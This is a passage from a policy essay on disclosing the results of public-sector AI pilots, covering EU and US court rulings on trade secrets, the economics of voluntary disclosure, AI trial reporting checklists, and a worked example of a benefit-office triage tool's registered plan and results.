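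| Appointment of the ethics adviser | Nothing, on the reason the agency gave | The document, without personal data |
| Quality plan and four progress reports | Everything | Nothing |

The court left REA to decide exactly which passages to release, and ordered it to deal with the authorisation documents it had ignored.

The secrets in the second row matter less than those in the first and last. The ethics reports discussed how the lie detector might wrongly accuse honest travellers, which is what a traveller would most want to know. The progress reports compared the project's technical results with its performance targets. REA argued that rivals could use these reports to skip steps that had proved irrelevant or unnecessary. The agency presented this as a harm, although a public funder would normally want the next project to avoid unproductive work. The EU General Court kept the reports secret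 mainly because they described the consortium's strategy, methods and system design in detail.

The case does not settle whether a measured error rate can be a trade secret, because the project may not have measured one. Patrick Breyer says that the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted, in answer to his parliamentary questions, that the project had not evaluated its error rate, what share of people it classed as liars, or whether it made more mistakes with some groups. If he is right, the secret document discussed errors without giving a measured rate.

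Breyer also removed the black bars from one of the communication plans and published it. He says the hidden text showed the consortium planning to lobby for laws that would permit its technology. The judges criticised what he had done but agreed that the agency had wrongly withheld passages on promoting the project to people other than commercial partners.

### Why public funding was not enough

Breyer argued that taxpayers had paid for the research, that scientists, journalists and voters needed to see it, and that the technology threatened fundamental rights. Under EU law on access to documents, an "overriding public interest" can outweigh a commercial one. The General Court found no such interest in his case.

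1. Under the Horizon 2020 rules, the participants own the results they produce and may exploit them commercially. Universities can have commercial interests too.
2. The person asking for a document must show why transparency is especially important in that case. A general appeal to openness is not enough.
3. The Horizon rules and the grant agreement already catered for the public. Participants had to spread their results by suitable means, give free access to any peer-reviewed articles and supply summaries for publication, all subject to protection of their legitimate interests.
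4. iBorderCtrl was still a research project, so people could debate the technology later, using whatever results came out.

Breyer appealed to the Court of Justice, which ruled against him in September 2023, nearly five years after his request. By then he no longer disputed that the documents were commercially sensitive, but he argued that this should not decide the matter. According to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, the judges accepted that an EU-funded project to develop new technology can create a genuine public interest in access, but found that this general ground did not justify overriding the reasons for secrecy.

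The higher court also found two mistakes in the General Court's judgment. The General Court had counted the right of EU institutions and governments to request information about the project as a safeguard for the public, although those bodies must keep what they receive confidential. It had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, although having that duty does not prove that they fulfilled it. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had included both points only for completeness.

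Patrick Breyer, the claimant, gives a more optimistic reading of the rulings in *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. He concludes that only the tools and technologies developed in a project can be secret, that results are not automatically trade secrets, and that people can request documents while a project is still running. The second point is correct but incomplete, because the General Court also said that results can have commercial value that deserves protection.

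The judgment is most useful for a disclosure rule where it relies on the funding terms. The judges thought the public interest was safe because legislators and the grant agreement had already balanced publicity against secrecy, and they declined to change that balance. Legislators could change it for high-stakes AI trials, for example by requiring every participant to publish its main outcome figures and counts of harm. When the iBorderCtrl parties signed their grant agreement, they marked nearly all the documents confidential. The EU General Court treated that label as a sign of sensitivity, but held that the agency still had to check the contents. A ministry could instead label the results public from the outset.

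Like the vendors, REA had warned that researchers would stay out of funded projects if their confidential documents might reach outsiders. The General Court called the worry unfounded, because officials weigh each request and protect legitimate interests. That reasoning reassures vendors only if a disclosure rule also protects real trade secrets.

### Clinical reports and vaccine tests

Drug companies have had less success in keeping results secret. In January 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided two cases brought by PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health. The companies had sued to stop the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from releasing reports, as it had agreed to do, that they had submitted when applying to sell medicines. According to the court's press release, a company objecting to access must describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose release would harm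 it. The EMA reported that the judges saw no proven harm from releasing the clinical study and toxicology reports in these cases.

The request in the PTC case came from a competitor, according to the law firm Fieldfisher, so this was the situation AI vendors fear. The judges still refused to presume that clinical study reports are confidential.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2025) describes a case with the opposite outcome. A man had asked the EMA for documents on BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, Comirnaty, and received redacted copies. In November 2025 the General Court let the EMA withhold the numerical results of tests on the vaccine's active substance and finished product, along with the test settings. The EMA had explained that rivals working with similar technology could use the numbers to save scientific effort and money. The judges required it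 to show that this harm was reasonably foreseeable, but not to quantify it. Chambers' *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request* reports that an appeal is pending.

The tests in this ruling examined what the vaccine was made of, not what happened to people who received it. The numbers came from BioNTech's own manufacturing know-how, and the EMA had disclosed the conclusions it drew from the data. An AI vendor could quote the ruling to argue that test numbers are secret, and its engineering tests during development are a fair parallel. The share of benefit claimants whom its software wrongly flagged is much closer to a clinical result.

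Whether the agency wants to publish seems to matter a good deal. The EMA won both the 2020 cases, in which it wanted to publish, and the vaccine case, in which it wanted to withhold. REA lost part of its case but was able to withhold its most sensitive documents. So a ministry that has decided to publish the results of an AI pilot is in a stronger position than a campaigner trying to force a ministry to publish them.

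Public interest sometimes overrides commercial interests. LexisNexis' *Overriding public interest requires disclosure of EU harmonised standards* (2024) covers a ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the public must be able to read four European technical standards. Companies that follow such standards can benefit from a legal presumption that their products are safe. Pilot results don't have that legal status, so the ruling supports disclosing them only by analogy.

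### The American rules

American law makes it easier for a company to block a request for records. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. The department refused, and the lower courts ordered it to release the figures because nobody had shown that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The department did not appeal, but a trade association of food retailers did, and won.

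The Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show substantial harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information stays confidential if the government gave no such assurance.

A vendor that never publishes its error rates and has a promise of secrecy from the agency can therefore probably stop a newspaper from getting them, even if their release would do no harm. Agencies should be careful about what they promise, because a vendor will find it hard to claim that it handed over the main results in confidence if the contract said from the start that the agency would publish them.

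A law that orders publication avoids much of this argument. When the US health department wrote its detailed rule on reporting clinical trials in 2016, companies objected that posting results for unapproved products would reveal commercial secrets. The department required those results anyway, but addressed the objection by letting sponsors still seeking approval post later and by allowing redactions. Sponsors can redact trade secrets from the trial plan they post with the results, unless the rule itself requires the information. They cannot redact outcome figures or adverse events.

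### Which lines of a pilot report could be secret

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes steps to protect. Even a very high error rate could qualify, since hiding it helps the vendor sell. A better test for a disclosure rule, drawn from the EMA's reasoning in the vaccine case, is whether a rival could use the information to develop its own product more cheaply. The test gives roughly these answers for an AI pilot.

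| Part of the report | Plausibly secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and source code | Yes | A rival could copy the product |
| Input features and how much each one counts | Often | They show how the vendor solved the problem |
| Decision threshold | Sometimes | Tuning can take skill, but the public body may have chosen the setting |
| Engineering tests during development | Often | They could save a rival time and money |
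| Dates, number of cases, software version | No | They describe the trial |
| Error rates, including rates for each group | No | Nobody can rebuild the software from them |
| Harms, complaints and successful appeals | No | They happened to members of the public |
| Outcomes compared with ordinary practice | No | The public body ran the trial to find them out |
| Reason for stopping | Rarely | Only a detailed technical explanation would reveal much |

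Thresholds are the hardest item, because changing one trades false alarms against missed cases, as with the New York scanners. If the vendor wants to keep the threshold secret, the public body can publish its figures for false alarms and missed cases together, so readers can see the trade-off without seeing the threshold itself.

REA's point about skipped steps applies even to the rows marked "no". A report that an approach failed will save rivals some effort, even if it contains little technical detail. The vendor loses a small competitive advantage, but other hospitals and benefit offices can avoid a useless purchase. That seems fair when public money paid for the trial.

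### Silence as bad news

Perhaps vendors don't need to be forced to publish. Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies will voluntarily reveal almost everything if buyers know they have something to reveal, which economists call unravelling.

Suppose a public registry shows that five vendors have each finished a trial of software that helps staff process benefit claims. The tools save 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 minutes per claim. Each vendor knows its own figure but buyers don't, and buyers pay more for tools they expect to save more time.

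If all five vendors stay silent, the buyer expects the average, 6 minutes. The vendors with 10 and 8 can do better by publishing, so they do. The buyer now knows that the silent three are the weaker ones, with an average of 4, so the vendor with 6 publishes. That leaves an average of 3, and the vendor with 4 publishes too. Only one vendor is still silent, so the buyer can tell that its tool is the worst.

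Suppose instead that there is no registry, and that 20 other vendors sell similar tools but have never run a trial. Their tools also save 6 minutes on average. A buyer can't tell a vendor with a hidden result from one with no result, and so will expect about 5.7 minutes from any silent vendor. The vendors whose tools save 4 and 2 minutes can therefore benefit from withholding their results. The published results are then 10, 8 and 6, an average of 8 minutes, although the five tested tools save 6 on average. Registration makes silence informative because it shows buyers which vendors have run trials.

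Even with a registry, small costs can keep vendors from publishing. If the legal fees and staff time for publishing are equivalent to 1.5 minutes, a vendor with a result of 4 minutes would rather stay silent and be taken for one with 3. A loose trade-secret exemption would do more damage. Buyers could no longer assume that a silent vendor had a bad result, since it might have a legitimate reason not to publish, and every vendor with bad results would claim to have that reason.

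People also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player had to guess it. Players tended to withhold low numbers, and the guessers did not lower their guesses enough when the other player said nothing.

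Most of the registered AI studies that Maru and colleagues traced had no results, which fits this pattern. The comparison is imperfect because most sponsors were hospitals and universities with nothing to sell. But many public pilots are also run by bodies that would gain nothing from revealing a good result, so registration alone probably would not lead them to disclose their results.

### When disclosure reduces the number of trials

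Some economic models support the vendors' prediction. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled a drug company that decides whether to run a trial and what to report. They found that a compulsory registry combined with a voluntary database of results could produce full transparency, much as in the example above. But in their model, a company that can no longer hide failures gains less from running trials, so it runs fewer of them. In principle the authors preferred the voluntary database without the compulsory registry, but they gave the registry qualified support when doctors cannot correctly predict which trials companies will run.

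That exception may fit public buyers of AI well. A council officer who buys software once every few years is unlikely to guess how many pilots a vendor has run elsewhere.

Henry (2009) reached a related result with a different argument in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*. In the paper's model, a company does research to persuade a decision-maker who cannot see how much it has done. A company that stops early and reports only a few results appears to be hiding others. To prove its honesty, it does more research than it otherwise would and reports all of it. Mandatory disclosure removes the suspicion, so the company no longer has a reason to do the extra research. Society may lose useful information as a result, even though the company would have done that research for its own purposes.

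A rough calculation shows how strong the deterrent could be. Suppose a pilot costs a vendor £40,000 to run, has a 30 per cent chance of success, and brings in £200,000 in profit if it succeeds. A failure loses the vendor £100,000 of business elsewhere, but only if it is published. If failures stay hidden, the vendor expects to make 0.3 × 200,000 − 40,000 = £20,000, so it runs the pilot. If failures are published, it also expects to lose 0.7 × 100,000 = £70,000, which would leave it £50,000 behind, so it does not run the pilot.

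The table gives the lowest chance of success at which the vendor would go ahead.

| Conditions | Lowest chance of success |
|---|---|
| Failures stay hidden | 20% |
| Failures are public | 47% |
| Failures are public, and success is worth £300,000 because buyers trust it more | 35% |
| Failures are public, and the funder pays the £40,000 | 33% |
| Failures are public, buyers trust success more and the funder pays | 25% |

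The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters. Mandatory publication deters trials that are unlikely to succeed. Some of those are not worth running, but a public funder may want others, since its purpose is often to try things that companies would not risk alone. The funder can bring back many of these trials by paying the vendor's costs. It also helps that a good result is worth more when everybody knows that bad results are published too. A vendor that lends its system for free covers its own costs, so it would be the first to leave.

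### What drug companies do when a rival fails

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied how drug companies react to news that a competitor has dropped a project. A company might welcome having one fewer rival, or it might take the failure as a warning about its own drug. Krieger compared projects before and after such news, using other projects as a control group, and found that the warning mattered more. Companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project when the failed drug was for the same market and used the same technology.

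This supports the objection in one respect, because rivals use each other's failures, so a company that reveals one gives them useful information. It also supports publication, because companies stopped spending money on approaches that had probably failed already, and fewer patients would have taken part in hopeless trials. Some companies may have abandoned good drugs too quickly. The study doesn't show how much a vendor loses by revealing its own failure, since it measured what competitors did next.

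An AI vendor can fix a tool that fails and run another pilot within months, whereas a drug that fails a large trial is usually finished. A published failure should therefore do less lasting damage to an AI vendor than to a drug company, provided that the record names the version tested and later results appear next to it. Rivals may also learn less from the failure, because a triage tool can fail in one hospital through poor staff training or old computers. But many products now rely on the same few underlying models. The British police assistant CoPA, for example, uses OpenAI's. If a product fails because of its underlying model, competitors that use the same model have good reason to pay attention.

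Deterrence could do more harm in AI for another reason. A drug company can't sell its product without trials, but outside medical devices, a vendor can often sell AI software that nobody has tested on real cases. If disclosure applied only to pilots, the vendor could avoid it by offering the product as a finished service. Public buyers would have to prevent this themselves, for instance by refusing long contracts for high-stakes software that has no published trial.

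There is little direct evidence on how AI vendors would respond to mandatory disclosure. WISeR attracted far more applicants than it had places, even though CMS planned an independent evaluation and its records were open to information requests. But WISeR also offered generous payments, so its popularity is weak evidence of how vendors would respond to the same conditions on a small grant.

Small companies have the strongest objection to disclosure. A large firm can absorb one bad result, but a start-up with a single product may not survive it. The start-up may also need a few months to file a patent or repair a fault before competitors read about it, and a short, fixed delay in publication would help it do that. The ten-year maximum delay that British regulators allow for medicines would outlast most AI products, so the results would have little practical use by the time they were published.

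A funder could also measure how much a publication requirement deters applicants. It could run two otherwise similar grant rounds, require publication in only one, and compare the number and quality of the applications.

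## What a published record of an AI pilot would need to contain

A funder that asks only for "the results" may get very little. The New York police issued a four-sentence statement to fulfill the mayor's promise to publish. A disclosure rule therefore has to list what sponsors must publish. Medicine has been refining such lists since 1996, and they are the best starting point.

### What the medical checklists cover

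The 2010 edition of CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, has 25 items. They cover who could take part, what each group received, the main outcome, how many people dropped out, the size of the effect and its range of uncertainty, the harms, who funded the trial and why it ended. Almost all of this applies to an AI pilot in a benefit office as well as to a trial in a hospital.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for AI to the CONSORT guidelines. Under this extension, CONSORT-AI, researchers also report the algorithm's version, its input data, how they handled poor-quality data, the algorithm's output and how staff used it. They analyse the system's errors or explain why they have not.

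Most public pilots are not randomised, and a second checklist, DECIDE-AI, suits those better. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents it for small, early tests of any design in live care. Its 27 items put more weight on safety and on how staff work with the system.

Researchers follow these lists unevenly. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 randomised trials against CONSORT-AI. The median trial met 90 per cent of the items, but only 20 per cent of trials stated the algorithm's version, and only 31 per cent gave the location of the full protocol. A buyer who reads the other 80 per cent can't tell which version was tested. A web form that requires the version would solve much of this.

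### Which system, with which prompts

A product's name doesn't identify which version was tested. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) criticised a review of language models in mental health care for pooling studies of "GPT-4", a name OpenAI used for several versions. Between the March and June 2023 versions, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. Zhang argues that the pooled figure matches no system a clinician could use.

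*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a detailed template for studies in which AI agents replace human participants. Researchers enter the exact model version, the date they used it, the full text of the prompts, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

Such choices can determine the result. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number just seen, in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. Some combinations showed a stronger effect than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A vendor can legitimately try fifty prompts on an office's old files and register the best one, but that prompt will probably do worse on new files.

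Few researchers record all this. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers 31 studies of AI in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, and only 3 fully reported the model's settings. None of the eight chatbot studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* gave its prompts in full.

A public body may not know these details, because its vendor often builds on another company's model, which that company can update without asking anyone. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report the model version at the start of the pilot and every later change. If the vendor claims its prompts are trade secrets, the public record can include a summary of the instructions instead of their exact wording.

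Changes to the system during the trial are harder to handle. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the DECIDE-AI experts disagreed about whether to modify a system during an evaluation, because doing so can muddle the results. CONSORT-AI does not cover systems that keep learning from new data. Forbidding changes is unrealistic because it could force a hospital to keep using software with a known fault. Vaccaro suggests writing the rule for a change into the plan, for example "if accuracy falls below 20 per cent, we will lengthen the context". For unforeseen changes, the record should at least give separate results before and after each one.

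Someone also has to keep the registry entry up to date. *Everything but the Software* (2026), an experiment on AI models, disclosed unregistered amendments and sixteen versions of its procedure. But some fields of its registration still described three groups when the experiment had five.

### Results for a version that no longer exists

A pilot that runs for six months and reports a year later describes software that is at least a year old. By then the vendor may have replaced the model several times, and may truthfully say that the tested version is no longer sold. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "intervention drift". It is the most serious objection to publishing results late, and a reason to set shorter deadlines than medicine does.

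Harrison and colleagues, who tested an AI tutor in English secondary schools, argue that parts of a product change at different speeds. The model and the screen design may change within months. Functions such as feedback on a pupil's weak points last longer, and the teaching purpose lasts longer still. A result can therefore inform decisions about later tools that do the same job in the same setting.

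Some findings from a pilot will carry over to an updated model better than others. If a pilot shows that caseworkers stop reading claims once software has ranked them, or that applicants leave half the form blank, a better model won't change either habit much. Error rates carry over worst, and Zhang's example shows that an update can raise them as well as lower them.

Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), whose review Zhang criticised, accept in *Authors' Reply* that versions differ, but note that treatments in medical reviews are rarely identical either. They interpret their pooled figure as an average over closely related models, not as the performance of any one. That average is useful to a council choosing a type of tool. If eight pilots of claim-ranking software, using different models, had saved no time, a ninth vendor would need to explain what had changed.

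The office can also update part of the result at little expense. If it keeps the trial's cases, with a reviewer's verdict on each, it can run every new version on them and add the new error rates to the record. These tests don't measure how staff would react to the new version, and data protection law may limit how long the office can keep the case files.

### What staff did, and compared with what

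CONSORT-AI requires authors to explain how the output contributed to decisions and to report any departure from the planned use. A record should therefore state who saw the output and when, whether they could overrule it, and how often they did. But a log of clicks doesn't show whether anyone thought about the case. If staff almost never overruled the software, it may have been excellent or they may have been too busy to check it, and only a reviewer's verdict on the same cases can show which.

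The record would need to describe exactly what the comparison group did. In Harrison's trial the control pupils revised as usual, and some classes used other digital platforms, so the estimate is the tutor's advantage over ordinary revision, not over no revision. In an office pilot, staff in the control group may use their own chatbots without telling anyone, which would make the tested tool look less useful than it is. Many small pilots will have no comparison group, and their sponsors should have to write "none" so that readers know the pilot can't show an improvement.

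The rule for reporting error rates by population group should be stricter than in medicine, where CONSORT-AI only encourages researchers to compare them. Agencies may not hold data on ethnicity or disability, and the groups are often too small for a reliable comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself. Imprecise figures are still better than none, because other offices can combine them with their own.

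The same guidelines list harms that AI trials tend to miss, such as staff losing skills or relying on the tool too much, and advise measuring harms the same way in both groups. An office that looks for harm only where it used the software will miss any harm in the other group. Some harms appear after the pilot has ended, so the record needs to allow later additions.

### What it cost and why it ended

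The DECIDE-AI experts dropped two draft items on health economics, the only items with a median score below 7 out of 9. Many of the experts thought economics belonged in a separate evaluation. That may be right for an early clinical study, but a council about to buy software needs to know the cost. Vendors often discount or waive the pilot price, so it is more useful to report the staff hours spent on training, checking and correcting, and the price the vendor would charge afterwards.

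The reason for stopping is the easiest entry to leave vague. "Strategic changes" could mean that the system had a dangerous fault or that a new minister took office. It would help if the official chose at least one reason from a fixed list (planned end, no benefit, harm, cost, vendor withdrawal, or replacement by another product) and added a sentence of explanation. The plan can also set a threshold for ending the pilot early, so that readers can see whether the sponsor kept to it.

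### Small pilots and busy staff

Officials worry that journalists and rivals will misread a small pilot, and that is easy to do. In Harrison's trial, the tutor raised test scores by 0.33 standard deviations overall. Among disadvantaged pupils the estimate was 0.28, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.59. Because that interval includes zero, a hasty reader could report that the tutor doesn't help poor children, when the trial had too few of them to be sure.

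Stating the result in a standard sentence reduces the risk of exaggeration. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template in which the author fills in the people studied, the AI they had access to, the effect and its interval, the comparison and the period. The template ends with a statement that any broader claim needs more evidence. A press officer can still exaggerate, but the correct sentence will be easy to find in the published record.

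It makes sense for every sponsor to register and complete a short form, and for only those with large or especially risky pilots to write a full report. Exempting small pilots entirely would be simpler, but selective publication exaggerates their results most, and a sponsor could split one large pilot into several exempt ones. Size is also a poor measure of stakes, as a test on forty people in immigration detention may matter more than one on forty thousand parking fines.

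A short form also answers much of the complaint about staff time if software fills in most of it. In Harrison's trial, a web platform assigned pupils to groups, checked the marks that teachers entered and produced the analysis for each class. The survey on how things had gone relied on teachers' goodwill, and only 6 of the 39 teacher-run trials returned it.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reach a similar view about benchmark tests of AI models. They say that checklists burden staff and duplicate work, so their system collects what is already public and accepts partly completed records. They also found that 96.5 per cent of benchmark results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. A compulsory scheme would have to be somewhat stricter, or sponsors would leave the awkward fields blank. Perhaps ten fields should be compulsory and the rest optional,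 with any blanks visible in the published record.

Writing a plan in advance takes time too. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, but still recommended it. Checking the forms may become easier. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, researchers had chatbots compare trial reports with CONSORT-AI. Some of the chatbots' disagreements with earlier human assessors were due to the humans' mistakes, but the researchers still want people to supervise the chatbots.

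### Fraud, security and small groups

Police and fraud teams have a stronger case for secrecy. But a fraudster could use an overall error rate only to estimate the odds of escaping detection, not to improve them. Detailed results are more dangerous to publish. If a benefit agency reports that its software misses most claimants who hide a partner's income, some people will use that information to cheat.

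Delayed release suits a weakness that the agency can repair. Security researchers commonly give a software company a fixed period to fix a flaw before they publish it, and an agency could similarly have, say, six months. If the weakness will last, the details can go into a confidential annex for an auditor or regulator. Officials might put everything embarrassing in the annex, so the public record should show a heading for each item removed, the reason, who approved it and when the restriction ends. The overall error rates should never go in the annex.

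Privacy is a problem even when the record contains no names. If a table shows that a town had two applicants of one nationality and that the software wrongly flagged both, their neighbours may work out who they are. The usual remedy is to hide counts below a minimum such as ten, but readers can calculate a single hidden count from the total. If the software missed 39 urgent claims in total and the visible groups add up to 36, the hidden count is 3. The office therefore has to hide a second figure or merge groups.

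Merging groups can also hide the unfairness that the breakdown was meant to reveal. An agency with this problem could give the full table to an auditor and publish the auditor's statement on whether any group's error rate exceeded a limit set in the registered plan.

### A worked record

For example, a city benefit office might test a tool that marks each emergency hardship claim urgent or routine, with caseworkers opening the urgent ones first. The office would register this plan before the first claim arrives.

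| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| System | Tool version 3.1, with the exact version of the language model behind it, temperature 0 and the date of the prompt |
| Use | Caseworkers see the mark and can overrule it |
| Cases | 2,000 claims, which a computer splits at random into two groups of 1,000 |
| Comparison | Caseworkers sort claims themselves |
| Main outcome | Share of urgent claims that a caseworker opens within one working day |
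| Who decides what was urgent | A senior caseworker reads all 2,000 claims afterwards without seeing the tool's marks |
| Success | A gain of at least 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval wholly above zero |
| Groups | Applicants writing in their first language, and others |
| Change of version | The office reports results before and after separately |
| Early stop | The office pauses if 20 urgent claims in the tool group wait over ten working days |

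The office expects one claim in five to be urgent, so only about 400 of the 2,000 claims count toward the main outcome. That gives the evaluation an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 13 points. The senior caseworker takes four minutes to read each claim, or 133 hours in all. This is the most time-consuming part of the evaluation, but without it the office could not count the urgent claims that the tool missed.

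| Result | With the tool | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims | 196 | 204 |
| Opened within one working day | 145 (74.0%) | 122 (59.8%) |
| First-language applicants | 113 of 141 (80.1%) | 89 of 146 (61.0%) |
| Other applicants | 32 of 55 (58.2%) | 33 of 58 (56.9%) |
| Urgent claims that waited over ten working days | 12 | 8 |

The gain is 74.0 − 59.8 = 14.2 points. Its standard error is √(0.740 × 0.260 ÷ 196 + 0.598 × 0.402 ÷ 204), or 4.65 points. The 95 per cent interval is 14.2 ± 1.96 × 4.65, or 5.1 to 23.3 points. The tool met the registered definition of success, although the true gain could be as low as half the target.

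The tool marked 39 of the 196 urgent claims as routine (20 per cent) and 121 of the 804 routine claims as urgent (15 per cent). Because routine claims were so common, 44 per cent of the claims it marked urgent were in fact routine. It missed 22 of 141 urgent claims from first-language applicants (16 per cent) and 17 of 55 from other applicants (31 per cent), a gap of 15 points with an interval from 2 to 29.

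Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to have gone to first-language applicants. For the others the gain was 1 point, with an interval from 17 points worse to 20 points better, so the pilot can't show whether the tool helped them. A record with only the average would have hidden this. The difference in long waits, 12 against 8, is a further warning but could easily be chance.

The remaining entries are short:

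- **Overruling:** Caseworkers changed 66 of the 1,000 marks. They moved 52 claims down to routine, 7 of them wrongly, and 14 up to urgent, 6 of them rightly.
- **Version:** The vendor replaced the underlying model after 1,240 claims. The gain was 14.6 points before the change and 13.6 after it.
- **Cost:** The licence cost £18,000. The tool led staff to open about 28 more urgent claims on time, which works out at roughly £640 each before training.
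- **Reason for ending:** Planned end. The office did not extend the pilot because the tool missed too many urgent claims from people writing in a second language.

The office publishes every error rate and redacts only a list of 14 phrases from the prompt. The published text still explains that the model looks for signs of homelessness, hunger and danger at home. The office gives this reason for the redaction: "Applicants could copy these phrases to move up the queue. The city auditor holds the full list. We will publish it when we replace the prompt, or after twelve months if that is sooner."
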